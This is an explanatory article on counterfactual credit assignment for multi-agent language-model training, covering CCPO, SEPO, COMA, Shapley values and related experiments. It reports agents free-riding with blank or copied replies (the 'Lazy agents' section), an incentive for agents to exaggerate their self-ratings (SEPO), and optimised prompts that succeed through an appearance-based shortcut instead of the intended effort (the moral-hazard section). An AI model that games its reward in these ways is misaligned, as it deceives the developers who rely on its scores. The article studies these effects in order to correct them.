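# Counterfactual credit assignment for teams of language-model agents

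## The problem of one reward for a whole team

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers now often combine several into a team, in which each model has a role such as planner, solver or checker, reads what the others have written and adds its own text. One model working in one role is called an agent, and several agents may run on the same underlying model. Developers can train the whole team together by having it attempt many tasks, scoring the final results, and adjusting the models to make high-scoring results more likely. But because the score is for the joint result, it doesn't show what each agent contributed. Working out each agent's contribution is called the credit assignment problem. It is older than language models and arises whenever several learners act together and only the outcome is scored.

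Counterfactual credit assignment addresses this problem by comparing the result of a run with the result that would have followed if one agent had been absent or had written something else. The difference is that agent's credit, which may well be negative. Developers can use it to train the agents or to explain why a run succeeded or failed.

### One run, from prompt to reward

In one kind of two-agent team, a planner reads a problem and writes a plan, and a solver reads both and writes the answer. Suppose the team is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The planner writes that one should count the multiples of 3, add the multiples of 5, and subtract the multiples of 15, which were counted twice. The solver works out 33 + 20 − 6 and answers 47. A checking program compares this with the stored answer and returns 1; it would have returned 0 for any other answer.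 Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, and Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, both train teams of this kind.

A message is the whole text an agent writes in one turn, and a decision point is the moment when the agent reads its context and writes that message. This run has two decision points. Its trace is the written record of everything that happened in the run. Here the trace contains the problem and two messages, but in larger teams it also includes tool calls and their results, memory reads, and choices about which agent acts next. The 1 at the end is the terminal reward. A rollout is a run sampled from start to finish, and a continuation is a run that starts from a recorded point in an earlier one.

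A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt and samples one, so the same prompt can produce different replies. On another draw, the planner could leave out the overlap. The solver could then add 33 and 20 and answer 53, or correct the mistake and still answer 47.

Suppose the planner writes the right plan half the time and the faulty one half the time. The solver reaches 47 in 80% of runs after the right plan, 40% after the faulty one, and 70% with no plan. The team then succeeds 60% of the time, so the solver would do better without a plan. These numbers are invented, but Li and colleagues report that in some pairings of models the solver alone outperforms the collaboration.

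### How a reward changes a model

Write $h$ for the context an agent reads, $a$ for the message it writes and $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ for the probability of that message, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. This rule for drawing messages is the agent's policy. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the average reward that follows message $a$ in context $h$. The expected reward is then $J=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\,Q(h,a)$, and since $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the direction in which to change $\theta$ so as to raise it is

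$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\,Q(h,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a \mid h)=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a \mid h)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average, so we can estimate it by sampling. Methods that do this are called policy gradient methods. The basic version, REINFORCE, runs the team, finds the change in $\theta$ that would make the sampled message more likely, and takes a step in that direction in proportion to the reward $R$. A training signal is gradient-correct if its expected update equals the gradient of the team's expected reward, as it does for REINFORCE.

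Correct on average is compatible with being very noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, REINFORCE makes every message that preceded a success more likely, poor ones included, and learns nothing directly from failures. The usual cure is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. This leaves the expected update alone, for a short reason:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a \mid h)\big]=b\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a \mid h)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid h)}=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a \mid h)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

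The probabilities add up to 1 whatever $\theta$ is, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The only condition is that $b$ must not vary with $a$, since otherwise it could not be factored out of the sum. It may depend on the problem, on other agents' earlier messages, or on the score of a separate run. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same rule, allowing any quantity that does not depend on the agent's own action.

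A natural choice is $V(h)$, the average reward over all the messages the agent might write in context $h$. Subtracting it gives the advantage, $A(h,a)=Q(h,a)-V(h)$, which measures how much better a message did than the agent's average message in the same context. In the example, the right plan has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 and the faulty plan has an advantage of −0.2.

Nobody knows $Q$ and $V$ in advance, of course. One can train a second model, a critic, to predict the reward to come, but such a critic is typically as large as the model it serves, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, scores them, and grades each against the rest:

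$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Four outputs with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Strictly speaking, the group mean breaks the rule about baselines because it includes $r_i$. The effect is small, since before dividing by the standard deviation, this only multiplies the expected update by $1-1/G$ and doesn't change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives some prompts more weight than others.

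GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so it doesn't distinguish between parts of a text. The formula for the advantage, $A_i$, is separable from the part of the algorithm that limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. *OR Else* (2026) keeps the formula and replaces that part. Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues instead replace the advantage with a new credit value and leave the optimizer mostly unchanged.

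### What goes wrong when every agent gets the same number

The simplest way to train the planner and the solver is to give both the terminal reward: $r_1=r_2=R$. This is shared reward. On average it is right. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its messages, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per message, and for each agent $k$

$$\nabla_{\theta_k}J=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_{\theta_k}\log\pi_k(a_k \mid h_k)\big].$$

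Shared reward therefore gives the correct gradient in expectation. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) concede this in *COSAC* before they list its failings, so the complaint must be about what happens in single runs and small batches.

One complaint is that agents are rewarded for successes they did nothing to bring about. In the example, 60 of 100 runs succeed, and 20 of those follow a faulty plan, so a third of the successes reinforce the planner's mistake. A planner that handed over a blank page would receive the same reward of 1 as the solver that did all the work. This is called free-riding, and it is Li and colleagues' main objection to shared reward.

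A shared reward alone does not make free-riding a habit, though, because a blank plan that leaves the outcome unchanged has an advantage of zero, and over enough runs the updates towards it and away from it cancel. Something else has to contribute, such as too few samples or a bias elsewhere in the training rule. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw one agent's influence shrink during training. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, they traced part of the problem to a term that divides by the number of turns and so favours short conversations.

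The other complaint is noise, and I suspect the first is mostly a special case of it.

With a baseline of 0.6, the right plan receives +0.4 in four runs out of five and −0.6 in the fifth. The average is the +0.2 it deserves, but the standard deviation is 0.4, twice as large, and all of that variation comes from the solver's luck. The solver's credit also depends on the planner's luck. The solver receives +0.4 whenever it succeeds, but it deserves only +0.2 for succeeding after a right plan, when it usually succeeds, and +0.6 for rescuing a faulty one.

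Larger teams make this worse. Deshmukh and colleagues find that the variance of the shared signal grows linearly with the number of agents. If the reward is a sum of independent terms of equal variance, one per agent, then in a team of ten, nine tenths of the variation in any agent's reward comes from the other nine. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) describes the same "signal-to-noise" problem in large groups of simple learning programs and compares shared reward to stock options. Options give an employee a reason to help the company, but they work less well in large firms, where one person can hardly see the effect of a day's work on the share price.

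### Difference rewards, aristocrats and COMA

Wolpert and Tumer's remedy was to subtract from the team's reward whatever the team would have earned anyway. Write $a_{-k}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $k$, and $c_k$ for some fixed default action. The difference reward is

$$D_k=R(a_k,a_{-k})-R(c_k,a_{-k}).$$

They named it the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. If the default is to do nothing, $D_k$ is removal credit, also called leave-one-out credit. For any default, the second term does not depend on agent $k$'s action, so if the other agents' actions are held fixed, any change in agent $k$'s action that raises $D_k$ also raises the team's reward.

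Using a difference reward instead of a shared one could improve results substantially. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari gave twenty agents one item each to pack into as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with a shared reward used 7.84 bins on average, and no run had come within one bin of the best packing. Agents with the difference reward used 3.32 bins on average, and 72% of runs had come within one bin of the best packing. Simulated annealing, a standard search method without learning agents, also beat the shared reward, with an average of 6.00 bins, though Wolpert and colleagues had tuned the annealing more.

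The weak spot is the default action. Wolpert and Tumer found that doing nothing is usually a poor choice, and that a default close to the agent's average behaviour gives a much clearer signal. Taken to its limit, this suggests subtracting the average over the agent's own possible actions, which they named the aristocrat utility:

$$U_k=R(a_k,a_{-k})-\sum_{a'}\pi_k(a')\,R(a',a_{-k}).$$

The average depends on the agent's current probabilities, which shift as soon as the agent starts learning from $U_k$, so its learning target is always based on its earlier behavior. Wolpert and Tumer often preferred a fixed default for this reason.

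Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, showed that policy gradient methods escape the snag. The subtracted average is a baseline, and by the derivation above it adds zero to the expected update, however the probabilities move. Their method, COMA, trains one central critic $Q(s,\mathbf{u})$ that sees the state $s$ and the actions $\mathbf{u}$ of all agents, and computes for agent $k$, with history $\tau_k$,

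$$A_k(s,\mathbf{u})=Q(s,\mathbf{u})-\sum_{u'}\pi_k(u' \mid \tau_k)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf{u}_{-k},u')\big).$$

The second term is the counterfactual baseline. The critic outputs values for all of one agent's actions in a single pass, so the sum takes little computation and no extra simulations. In battles from the computer game StarCraft, where each unit chooses from a small set of actions, COMA significantly outperformed the other actor-critic methods that Foerster and colleagues tried.

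All of these formulas hold the other agents' actions fixed. That makes sense when everyone acts at once. It makes none for a planner and a solver. If the solver's answer stays at 47 while the plan changes, the reward stays at 1, and the planner's credit is zero in every run. The agents further down the line have to be free to react. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore extend the aristocrat utility to teams that act in sequence, and arrive at the credit

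$$A_k=\mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1,\dots,a_k]-\mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}],$$

the change in the expected reward at the moment agent $k$ writes its message. Chen and colleagues define the credit of a message in the same way.

With the invented numbers, removal credit gives the right plan 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1 and the faulty plan 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. The sequential advantage gives them +0.2 and −0.2. Both methods score the plans 0.4 apart and lead to the same expected update. But the planner's removal credit averages −0.1, because this team would do better without it, while its advantage averages zero by construction. Of the two, only removal credit helps a developer decide whether to keep the planner.

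If every gradient-correct signal has the same expected update, the choice among them for training comes down to noise, and here a counterfactual can disappoint. Li and colleagues prove that the least noisy baseline for agent $k$ is

$$b^\star=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g_k\rVert^2R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g_k\rVert^2\big]},\qquad g_k=\nabla_{\theta_k}\log\pi_k(a_k \mid h_k),$$

an average of the reward that gives more weight to messages with a larger effect on the model. A removal baseline reduces noise, compared with no baseline, only if it tends to lie closer to $b^\star$ than zero does. In the example $b^\star$ is 0.6. A single run of the solver alone scores 1 or 0, with a mean squared distance from 0.6 of 0.22, against 0.36 for no baseline at all. That is an improvement, but the plain average of a large group of runs, which GRPO has already, would come closer still.

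### The Shapley value

Removing one agent from the full team is only one of the removals available. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, takes account of them all. Let $v(S)$ be the reward when only the agents in $S$ take part. Agent $k$'s value in a team $N$ of $n$ agents is

$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\big].$$

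The formula averages over every order in which the agents could join the team one at a time. The bracket is what $k$ adds when it joins, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ joined before it. In the example, the planner adds nothing if it joins first, since there is no answer without a solver, and −0.1 if it joins second, so its value is −0.05. The solver adds 0.7 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, so its value is 0.65. The two values add up to the team's 0.6.

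The first of four axioms, efficiency, requires that the agents' credits add up to the team's reward. Symmetry requires that two agents that always add the same amount receive the same credit, and the null player axiom requires that an agent that never adds anything receives zero. Additivity requires that if the reward is the sum of two scores, each agent's credit is the sum of its credits for those scores. Shapley proved that only his formula, the Shapley value, satisfies all four. Short accounts often leave out additivity, as does *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, but other formulas also satisfy the remaining three axioms.

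Computing the Shapley value exactly for $n$ agents requires evaluating $2^n$ teams, which is four for two agents and 1,024 for ten. Its axioms concern fair division, and they don't guarantee that training agents on their Shapley values follows the correct gradient of the team's reward. An agent's credit depends partly on how well it would do in smaller teams that no one intends to run.

### When an action is a whole text

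COMA computes its baseline by averaging over every action an agent could have taken, which is infeasible when the actions are messages. A message of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, is one of $10^{500}$ possibilities. One can only estimate this average, by sampling a few alternative messages from the same agent at the same decision point. A message's replacement credit is the reward that follows it minus the average reward that follows the alternatives.

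Text also makes it easier to test counterfactuals directly. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers adopted critics because the physical world is difficult or impossible to rewind. A conversation is a record, so one can copy it up to the planner's turn, insert a different plan, and let the solver continue to a new answer, provided the record contains everything the later agents depend on. Running several continuations of the same plan averages out chance variation in the solver's answers, which no baseline can do. There are also few points to examine because a whole message counts as one action. The workflows that Chen and colleagues tested had between 2 and 10 such points.

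Other assumptions of the older theory fit language-model teams less well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a second survey by the same researcher, lists seven differences between these teams and those of classical research. Perhaps the most awkward is that the number of agents can vary. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, trained its Kimi K2.5 model to decide how many helpers to start, up to 100. Applying the Shapley value to a team whose membership is itself a decision remains an open problem.

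Work on these questions is still a small part of the field. Zhang's survey of credit assignment covers 69 papers from January 2024 to the end of July 2026 and classifies 6 of them as multi-agent. Of the 56 papers that propose a credit assignment method proper, 4 are multi-agent. That count is somewhat too low because it leaves out the methods of Chen and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, which Zhang files under single agents and tools. Zhang's survey of multi-agent training, which runs to May 4, 2026, has 84 entries, including benchmarks and background works. The finest unit that receives a reward or credit signal is the agent in 23 entries and the message in 2. Of those 2, only the method of Chen and colleagues estimates what would have happened if the message had been different. Zhang selected the entries by hand and warns against treating the counts as shares of the whole field.

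## Removing an agent and comparing the results

Measuring removal credit requires running the team again without one agent. Li and colleagues build that extra run into training with Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization (CCPO). Their team has a Thinker, which reads a mathematics problem and writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads the problem and the reasoning and writes the answer. They correspond to the planner and solver in the earlier example.

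### One training step

For each problem, CCPO updates the Thinker as follows.

1. The Thinker writes a message and the Solver answers with that message in view. A checking program gives the answer a reward $R_j$ of 1 or 0. The team does this $N$ times, with $N=4$ in the experiments.
2. The Solver answers the same problem $N$ more times with no message from the Thinker. The checker gives these answers the rewards $S_j$.
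3. The difference $\Delta_j=R_j-S_j$ is the Thinker's removal credit in run $j$.
4. CCPO keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these differences over all problems, and shapes each difference into $r_j=\tanh\big((\Delta_j-\mu)/\sigma\big)$, which lies between −1 and 1.
5. It grades the shaped rewards for one problem against each other, as GRPO does: $A_j=(r_j-\bar r)/\mathrm{std}(r)$.
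6. Every token of the Thinker's message in run $j$ receives $A_j$, and the optimizer makes the message more or less likely accordingly.

With rewards of 0 and 1, there are four possible outcomes. The table below lists them for the invented team from the earlier example, which succeeds 60% of the time, while its Solver alone succeeds 70% of the time. The last two columns give the advantages in a group of four runs in which each outcome occurs once.

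| Team | Solver alone | Runs in 100 | Shared reward | Removal credit | Advantage, shared reward | Advantage, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 18 | 1 | +1 | +1.00 | +1.31 |
| right | right | 42 | 1 | 0 | +1.00 | +0.09 |
| wrong | wrong | 12 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | +0.09 |
| wrong | right | 28 | 0 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.50 |

A shared reward reinforces the Thinker equally whether or not the Solver needed its message. With CCPO, nearly all of the Thinker's positive credit comes from runs in which the team succeeded and the Solver failed when working alone, and nearly all of its negative credit comes from runs in which the Solver did better alone.

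However, the credit in the table is informative only when averaged over runs, because the solo answer is a fresh draw and the Solver may fail alone through bad luck. In the example, a faulty plan earns +1 in 12 of 100 runs, and a correct plan earns −1 in 14 of 100.

Step 5 then undoes most of the subtraction. Leaving the shaping aside, the quantity that reaches the Thinker is

$$\Delta_j-\bar\Delta=(R_j-\bar R)-(S_j-\bar S).$$

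The first bracket is what GRPO computes from shared reward. The second bracket depends only on chance variation in the Solver's solo runs, so it averages zero whatever message the Thinker writes. In the example, it raises the variance of the signal from 0.24 to 0.45. If the four solo runs all succeed or all fail, the second bracket is zero, and CCPO gives the Thinker the same advantages as shared reward.

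The shaping does little harm. Suppose a message leads the team to success with probability $p$, the Solver alone succeeds with probability $q$, and $f$ is the shaping function. The expected shaped reward is then a straight line in $p$ with slope

$$(1-q)\,[f(1)-f(0)]+q\,[f(0)-f(-1)],$$

which is positive for any increasing $f$. Better messages still get more credit, in proportion, and only the weight of the problem changes. With the numbers above, the weight runs from 0.78 for a problem the Solver never solves alone to 1.02 for one it always does, before the division in step 5.

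So if CCPO beats shared reward, a more accurate signal for the Thinker is unlikely to be the reason. The gain could come from the different weighting of problems, the signal for the Solver, or chance.

### The agent that cannot be removed

Without a Solver there is no answer, and the reward is 0. The Solver's removal credit would therefore equal $R_j$, which is just the shared reward. CCPO instead gives it a mixture of two scores:

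$$r_j^{\text{Solver}}=g\,z(R_j)+(1-g)\,z(S_j),\qquad g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu/\sigma}},$$

where $z$ standardizes each kind of reward by its own running mean and deviation. The gate $g$ rises when the Thinker has been helpful, so the Solver then learns more from the team's results and less from its own. In practice the gate barely moves. For the invented team it is 0.46. Even a Thinker that turned half of all failures-to-be into successes, in the sense of $\Delta=1$ in half the runs and 0 in the rest, would raise it only to 0.73.

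The team answer and the solo answer with the same index are sampled separately, so $S_j$ carries no information about the quality of the team answer. Using $S_j$ can train the Solver to work alone only if the update is also applied to the tokens of the solo answer.

Version 1 of the paper also had a design for voting, which Li and colleagues later dropped. Several agents answer independently, the majority decides, and an agent's removal credit is the change in reward when the votes are counted without it. This doesn't require generating any new text. The other agents' answers are also the same in both counts, so the randomness in them partly cancels out, unlike in the Thinker–Solver design. But if three voters are all right, removing any one of them changes nothing, so all three get zero. If two of the three are right and a tie counts as wrong, those two get +1 each. The credits then add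 up to 2 for a team reward of 1, so removal credit, unlike the Shapley value, does not divide the reward among the agents.

### Ratings instead of removal

The latest version adds a cheaper method, Self-Evaluated Policy Optimization (SEPO), which has the agents rate their own and each other's work on a fixed scale. An agent's score $s_i$ is a weighted average of its own rating and its partner's. SEPO converts the two scores into shares $w_i=s_i/(s_1+s_2)$ and subtracts the agent's average share over the group of runs, which leaves a bonus $b_i$. The checker's verdict is now +1 or −1, and the agent's reward is

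$$r_i=\begin{cases}+1+\lambda_{\text{credit}}\,b_i & \text{if the answer is right,}\\-1-\lambda_{\text{blame}}\,b_i & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the Thinker scores 3 and the Solver 1, and the Thinker's usual share is one half, so its bonus is +0.25. With both $\lambda$s set to 0.4, the Thinker receives 1.1 after a success and −1.1 after a failure, while the Solver receives 0.9 and −0.9. A higher rating therefore increases both an agent's reward for success and its penalty for failure.

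SEPO avoids the extra Solver runs, but it no longer tests a counterfactual. Its credit is only as accurate as the ratings, and if training also shapes how the agents rate, it gives them an incentive to exaggerate. On problems the team usually solves, an agent gains by rating itself above its own average. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings can be noisy or exploitable.

### Results with and without the Thinker

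Li and colleagues ran their main comparison on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They trained small open models with GRPO, once with a shared reward and once with CCPO. For three of the models, they also removed the Thinker after CCPO training and had the Solver answer alone. They report the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Untrained team | Shared reward | CCPO | CCPO, Thinker removed |
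|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 46.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-4B base | 46.4 | 78.0 | 79.4 | – |

CCPO scores higher with all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points. The agreement across models is some evidence that CCPO is better, but if the methods were equally good, CCPO would still lead on all four models about one time in sixteen.

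Every team does worse without its Thinker, so the Solvers have not learned to ignore it. But they keep most of what they learned when it is removed. After CCPO training, the Llama and Qwen2.5-7B Solvers working alone score slightly higher than the complete teams trained on shared reward. This is consistent with the suspicion that CCPO's gains come largely from the Solver. Testing whether CCPO made the Thinker more useful would require removing the Thinker from the shared-reward teams too and comparing the drops in score.

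The results are more mixed with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits updates per whole output instead of per token. Li and colleagues trained two models with GSPO and tested them on five sets of problems.

| Model | Test | Shared reward | CCPO | SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH500 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| | AIME25 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| | AMC23 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 35.0 |
| | Gaokao2023 | 46.2 | 47.0 | 46.5 |
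| | MinervaMath | 16.2 | 15.4 | 16.9 |
| OLMo 3-7B | MATH500 | 87.0 | 84.4 | 87.0 |
| | AIME25 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| | AMC23 | 82.5 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| | Gaokao2023 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| | MinervaMath | 27.9 | 30.2 | 26.5 |

CCPO scores higher than shared reward in four of these comparisons, ties in three and scores lower in three. SEPO scores higher in four, ties in four and scores lower in two. Some of the differences are tiny, since 2.5 points on AMC23 is one problem. But OLMo's loss of 2.6 points on MATH500 is larger than any of CCPO's gains there under GRPO, so it can't be dismissed if those gains are counted as meaningful. When the Thinker and the Solver used different base models, SEPO had the best scores on MATH500 and AMC23, and CCPO had the best scores on AIME25 and MinervaMath.

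CCPO also takes more computation. With $N=4$, shared reward needs four Thinker messages, four Solver answers and four checks per problem, while CCPO needs all of these plus four more answers and four more checks. Li and colleagues gave both methods one pass through the training data, and they don't claim that CCPO would outperform shared reward with the same amount of computation. They also don't test the latest version on teams of more than two agents.

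### Lazy agents

Zhang and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on whether free-riding develops in training, which is a separate question from whether CCPO cures it. They studied a team of two agents that share the same weights and work over several turns. A "meta-thinking" agent sets out the next step, and a reasoning agent carries it out. When they trained the team with ReMA, a shared-reward method that Li and colleagues also use as their baseline, the reasoning agent increasingly wrote blank replies or repeated what the other agent had said.

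One study measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one turn and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training with ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. An instruction to avoid trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6% but restored only part of the lost influence.

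Their explanation starts with how ReMA divides each run's update by its number of turns $T$. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run both succeed, each turn of the short run gets weight 1/2 and each turn of the long run 1/4, so the model learns more from the short one. Lazy runs tended to be short early in training. Zhang and colleagues add that when both runs fail, the short run receives the milder penalty. This seems to be a mistake, because their own inequality makes the short run's update larger whatever its sign, so a short failure receives the harsher penalty. The division therefore encourages short runs when the team succeeds and discourages them when it fails, and the net effect depends on how often the team succeeds.

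Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, drops the division and adds a bonus for influence. For a turn $s_t$ with the conversation so far $h_t$, the influence on the next turn is

$$\log\pi(s_{t+1}\mid h_t)-\log\pi(s_{t+1}\mid h_t\text{ without }s_t).$$

If the next turn is ten times as likely with $s_t$ in view, the influence is $\log 10\approx 2.3$. A single conversation gives a shaky estimate, so they average over turns with similar meaning from other runs. (They print the difference the other way round, which would make influential turns negative. Added with a positive weight, it would reward an agent for being ignored. Since influence rose in training, the sign or the weight was presumably reversed in practice.)

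Dr. MAMR also uses removal, but it removes a turn from the next agent's view, and its measure does not include reward. A misleading message that the next agent follows faithfully therefore scores as high as a helpful one. Dr. MAMR uses the terminal reward, which it keeps as a separate term, to distinguish the two.

The combination outperformed both a single agent and the ReMA team. Averaged over seven mathematics tests, the Dr. MAMR team scored 58.4% with a 7B model, compared with 55.1% for a model trained as a single agent and 52.0% for the ReMA team. With a 14B model, the figures were 62.5%, 58.1% and 57.2%. On OlympiadBench, the 7B team's score fell from 52.3% to 47.9% when Zhang and colleagues restored the division by turns, and to 45.3% when they removed the influence bonus instead. A third component, which lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, mattered less.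 Correcting the formula was not enough by itself, so the division cannot be the whole cause of laziness.

### When effort has a price

An agent may also contribute too little because it bears the whole burden of its effort but receives only a share of the benefit. Economists call this moral hazard when the effort is hidden. Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that no way of dividing a team's whole output among its members generally solves the problem. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns the problem into a text game. Each agent must choose among options with visible values, but one option is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which one, by giving up a local task worth 0.35 and incurring a query cost $k$. It can then post a warning.

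In one experiment Malenfant scripted the partner so that a query always led to team success, worth 1 in total, and not querying always led to failure. An agent that receives a share $\alpha$ of that success then gains by querying only if

$$\alpha>0.35+k.$$

At $k=0.10$, querying gains the team 1 at a cost of 0.45, but an agent with a share of 0.4 is better off doing its local task. Over nine query costs, the share at which three models began to query was close to the prediction, with an average difference of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sol always queried when doing so would have given it a net gain of 0.05, and never when it would have meant a net loss of 0.05.

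Other models were more generous. Claude Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the decisions in which it stood to lose by doing so, although it correctly identified the higher-payoff action every time. It evidently understood the incentive to free-ride but rarely acted on it, and its visible reasoning sometimes mentioned protecting the other agent from an unsafe choice.

Shared reward alone does not cause these problems, because every agent receives the whole terminal reward, so $\alpha$ is in effect 1. Moral hazard returns when a developer gives an agent a private reason to withhold effort, for example by penalizing long messages or separately rewarding a task of its own. Removal credit can deal with that case, because it credits an agent with the full difference its effort makes. If success requires both agents to query, each gets full credit and the total is twice the reward. A firm could not pay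 wages that way, but credits used for training don't have to add up to the team's reward.

Malenfant also found that a team can succeed without the effort the game was meant to elicit. GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts after reviewing past runs and their scores, raised the team success of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2% to 100%, while its rate of querying fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the original game the most attractive option was always the unsafe one, and the new prompts contained an instruction to avoid it. When Malenfant made the unsafe option independent of attractiveness, Muse succeeded 12.5% of the time with the new prompts and 89.1% with its original prompt. When the least attractive option was the unsafe one, it never succeeded with the new prompts and always succeeded with the original.

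Malenfant's counterfactual method, CREDIT, builds four versions of each two-agent game that look identical but hide different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearances can succeed in all four. It replays each version with a query and with the best available local action. The credit for querying is the smallest gain among the four versions, or zero if any version shows no gain. With prompts selected this way, Muse queried and succeeded in every test game under all three arrangements. The open model OLMo-7B reached 42.2% success in the original game, compared with 2.9% with ordinary GEPA, and often failed to use warnings it had received. Whether the credit gives a correct gradient matters for CCPO but not for CREDIT, which chooses prompts without changing the model's weights.

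### What the Solver reads when the Thinker is gone

Chen and colleagues object to deletion itself because it leaves a Solver that normally reads a problem and some reasoning with only the problem. Its behaviour may then be a poor measure of what a particular message was worth, and running it more often doesn't help because every run has the same unusual input.

They make this precise with the total-variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Let $P$ be the distribution of what a later agent reads when the earlier agent is present, and $P_\varnothing$ the distribution when its message is blank. If the later agent's prompt includes the message word for word, one can tell from the prompt whether the message was blank. The event "not blank" has probability $1-\pi(\varnothing\mid h)$ with the agent present and zero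 with it deleted, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,P_\varnothing)\ge 1-\pi(\varnothing\mid h).$$

Now let $V(o)$ be the expected reward after the later agent reads $o$. The bias that Chen and colleagues attribute to deletion is the resulting change in expected reward, and it has an upper bound:

$$B=\mathbb{E}_{P}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{P_\varnothing}[V],\qquad |B|\le(\max V-\min V)\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,P_\varnothing).$$

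If a Thinker never writes a blank message, the distance is 1, the largest possible. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound then only limits $B$ to between −1 and 1. Deletion could therefore distort credit badly, but we can't determine from the bound whether it does.

Chen and colleagues therefore measured the bias at one decision point in each of 150 MATH500 problems. Their team had a Reasoner, an Actor and a Verifier, all untrained, and they deleted the Reasoner's message. At each decision point, they sampled four messages, ran four continuations of each, and compared the average reward of these 16 runs with the reward after a blank message. A placeholder message gave the same results as a blank one.

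The absolute bias averaged about 0.16. It averaged 0.20 at the 52 points where the Reasoner's message strongly affected the final answer and the four messages led to different average rewards. Positive and negative values nearly cancelled at these points, with a mean of +0.02 and the middle half of the values between −0.08 and +0.19. At another 23 points, the message also affected the answer but all four alternatives earned the same reward, and the bias was exactly zero at 22 of them. Some of the measured size must be sampling error, which can reach 0.125 for an average of 16 runs, but 0.20 is as large as the difference between a good plan and an average one in the invented example.

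Whether $B$ is a bias depends on the question being asked. $B$ is the agent's average removal credit, which is the right number for a developer who might drop the planner and leave the solver unchanged, since the solver would then read the shorter prompt. It is less reliable if the developer would then retrain the solver or rewrite its instructions, because a solver that has always had a plan may do worse without one before those changes than after them.

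The objection matters much less for training. Removal credit compares every message the Thinker might write at one decision point with the same blank, so the bias shifts all their credits by the same amount. The order of the credits and the differences between them don't change, and by the rule about baselines, neither does the expected update. Chen and colleagues also say that the offset preserves the order. CCPO's group comparison removes the offset almost entirely from the Thinker's signal. Removal credit is therefore a biased estimate of the advantage, but it can still be gradient-correct.

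The defence holds only if the comparison run does not depend on the deleted message. CCPO meets this condition by having the Solver write a new answer from the problem alone. Deleting the Thinker's message from a record but keeping later responses to it would leave the baseline dependent on that message, and the update could be wrong.

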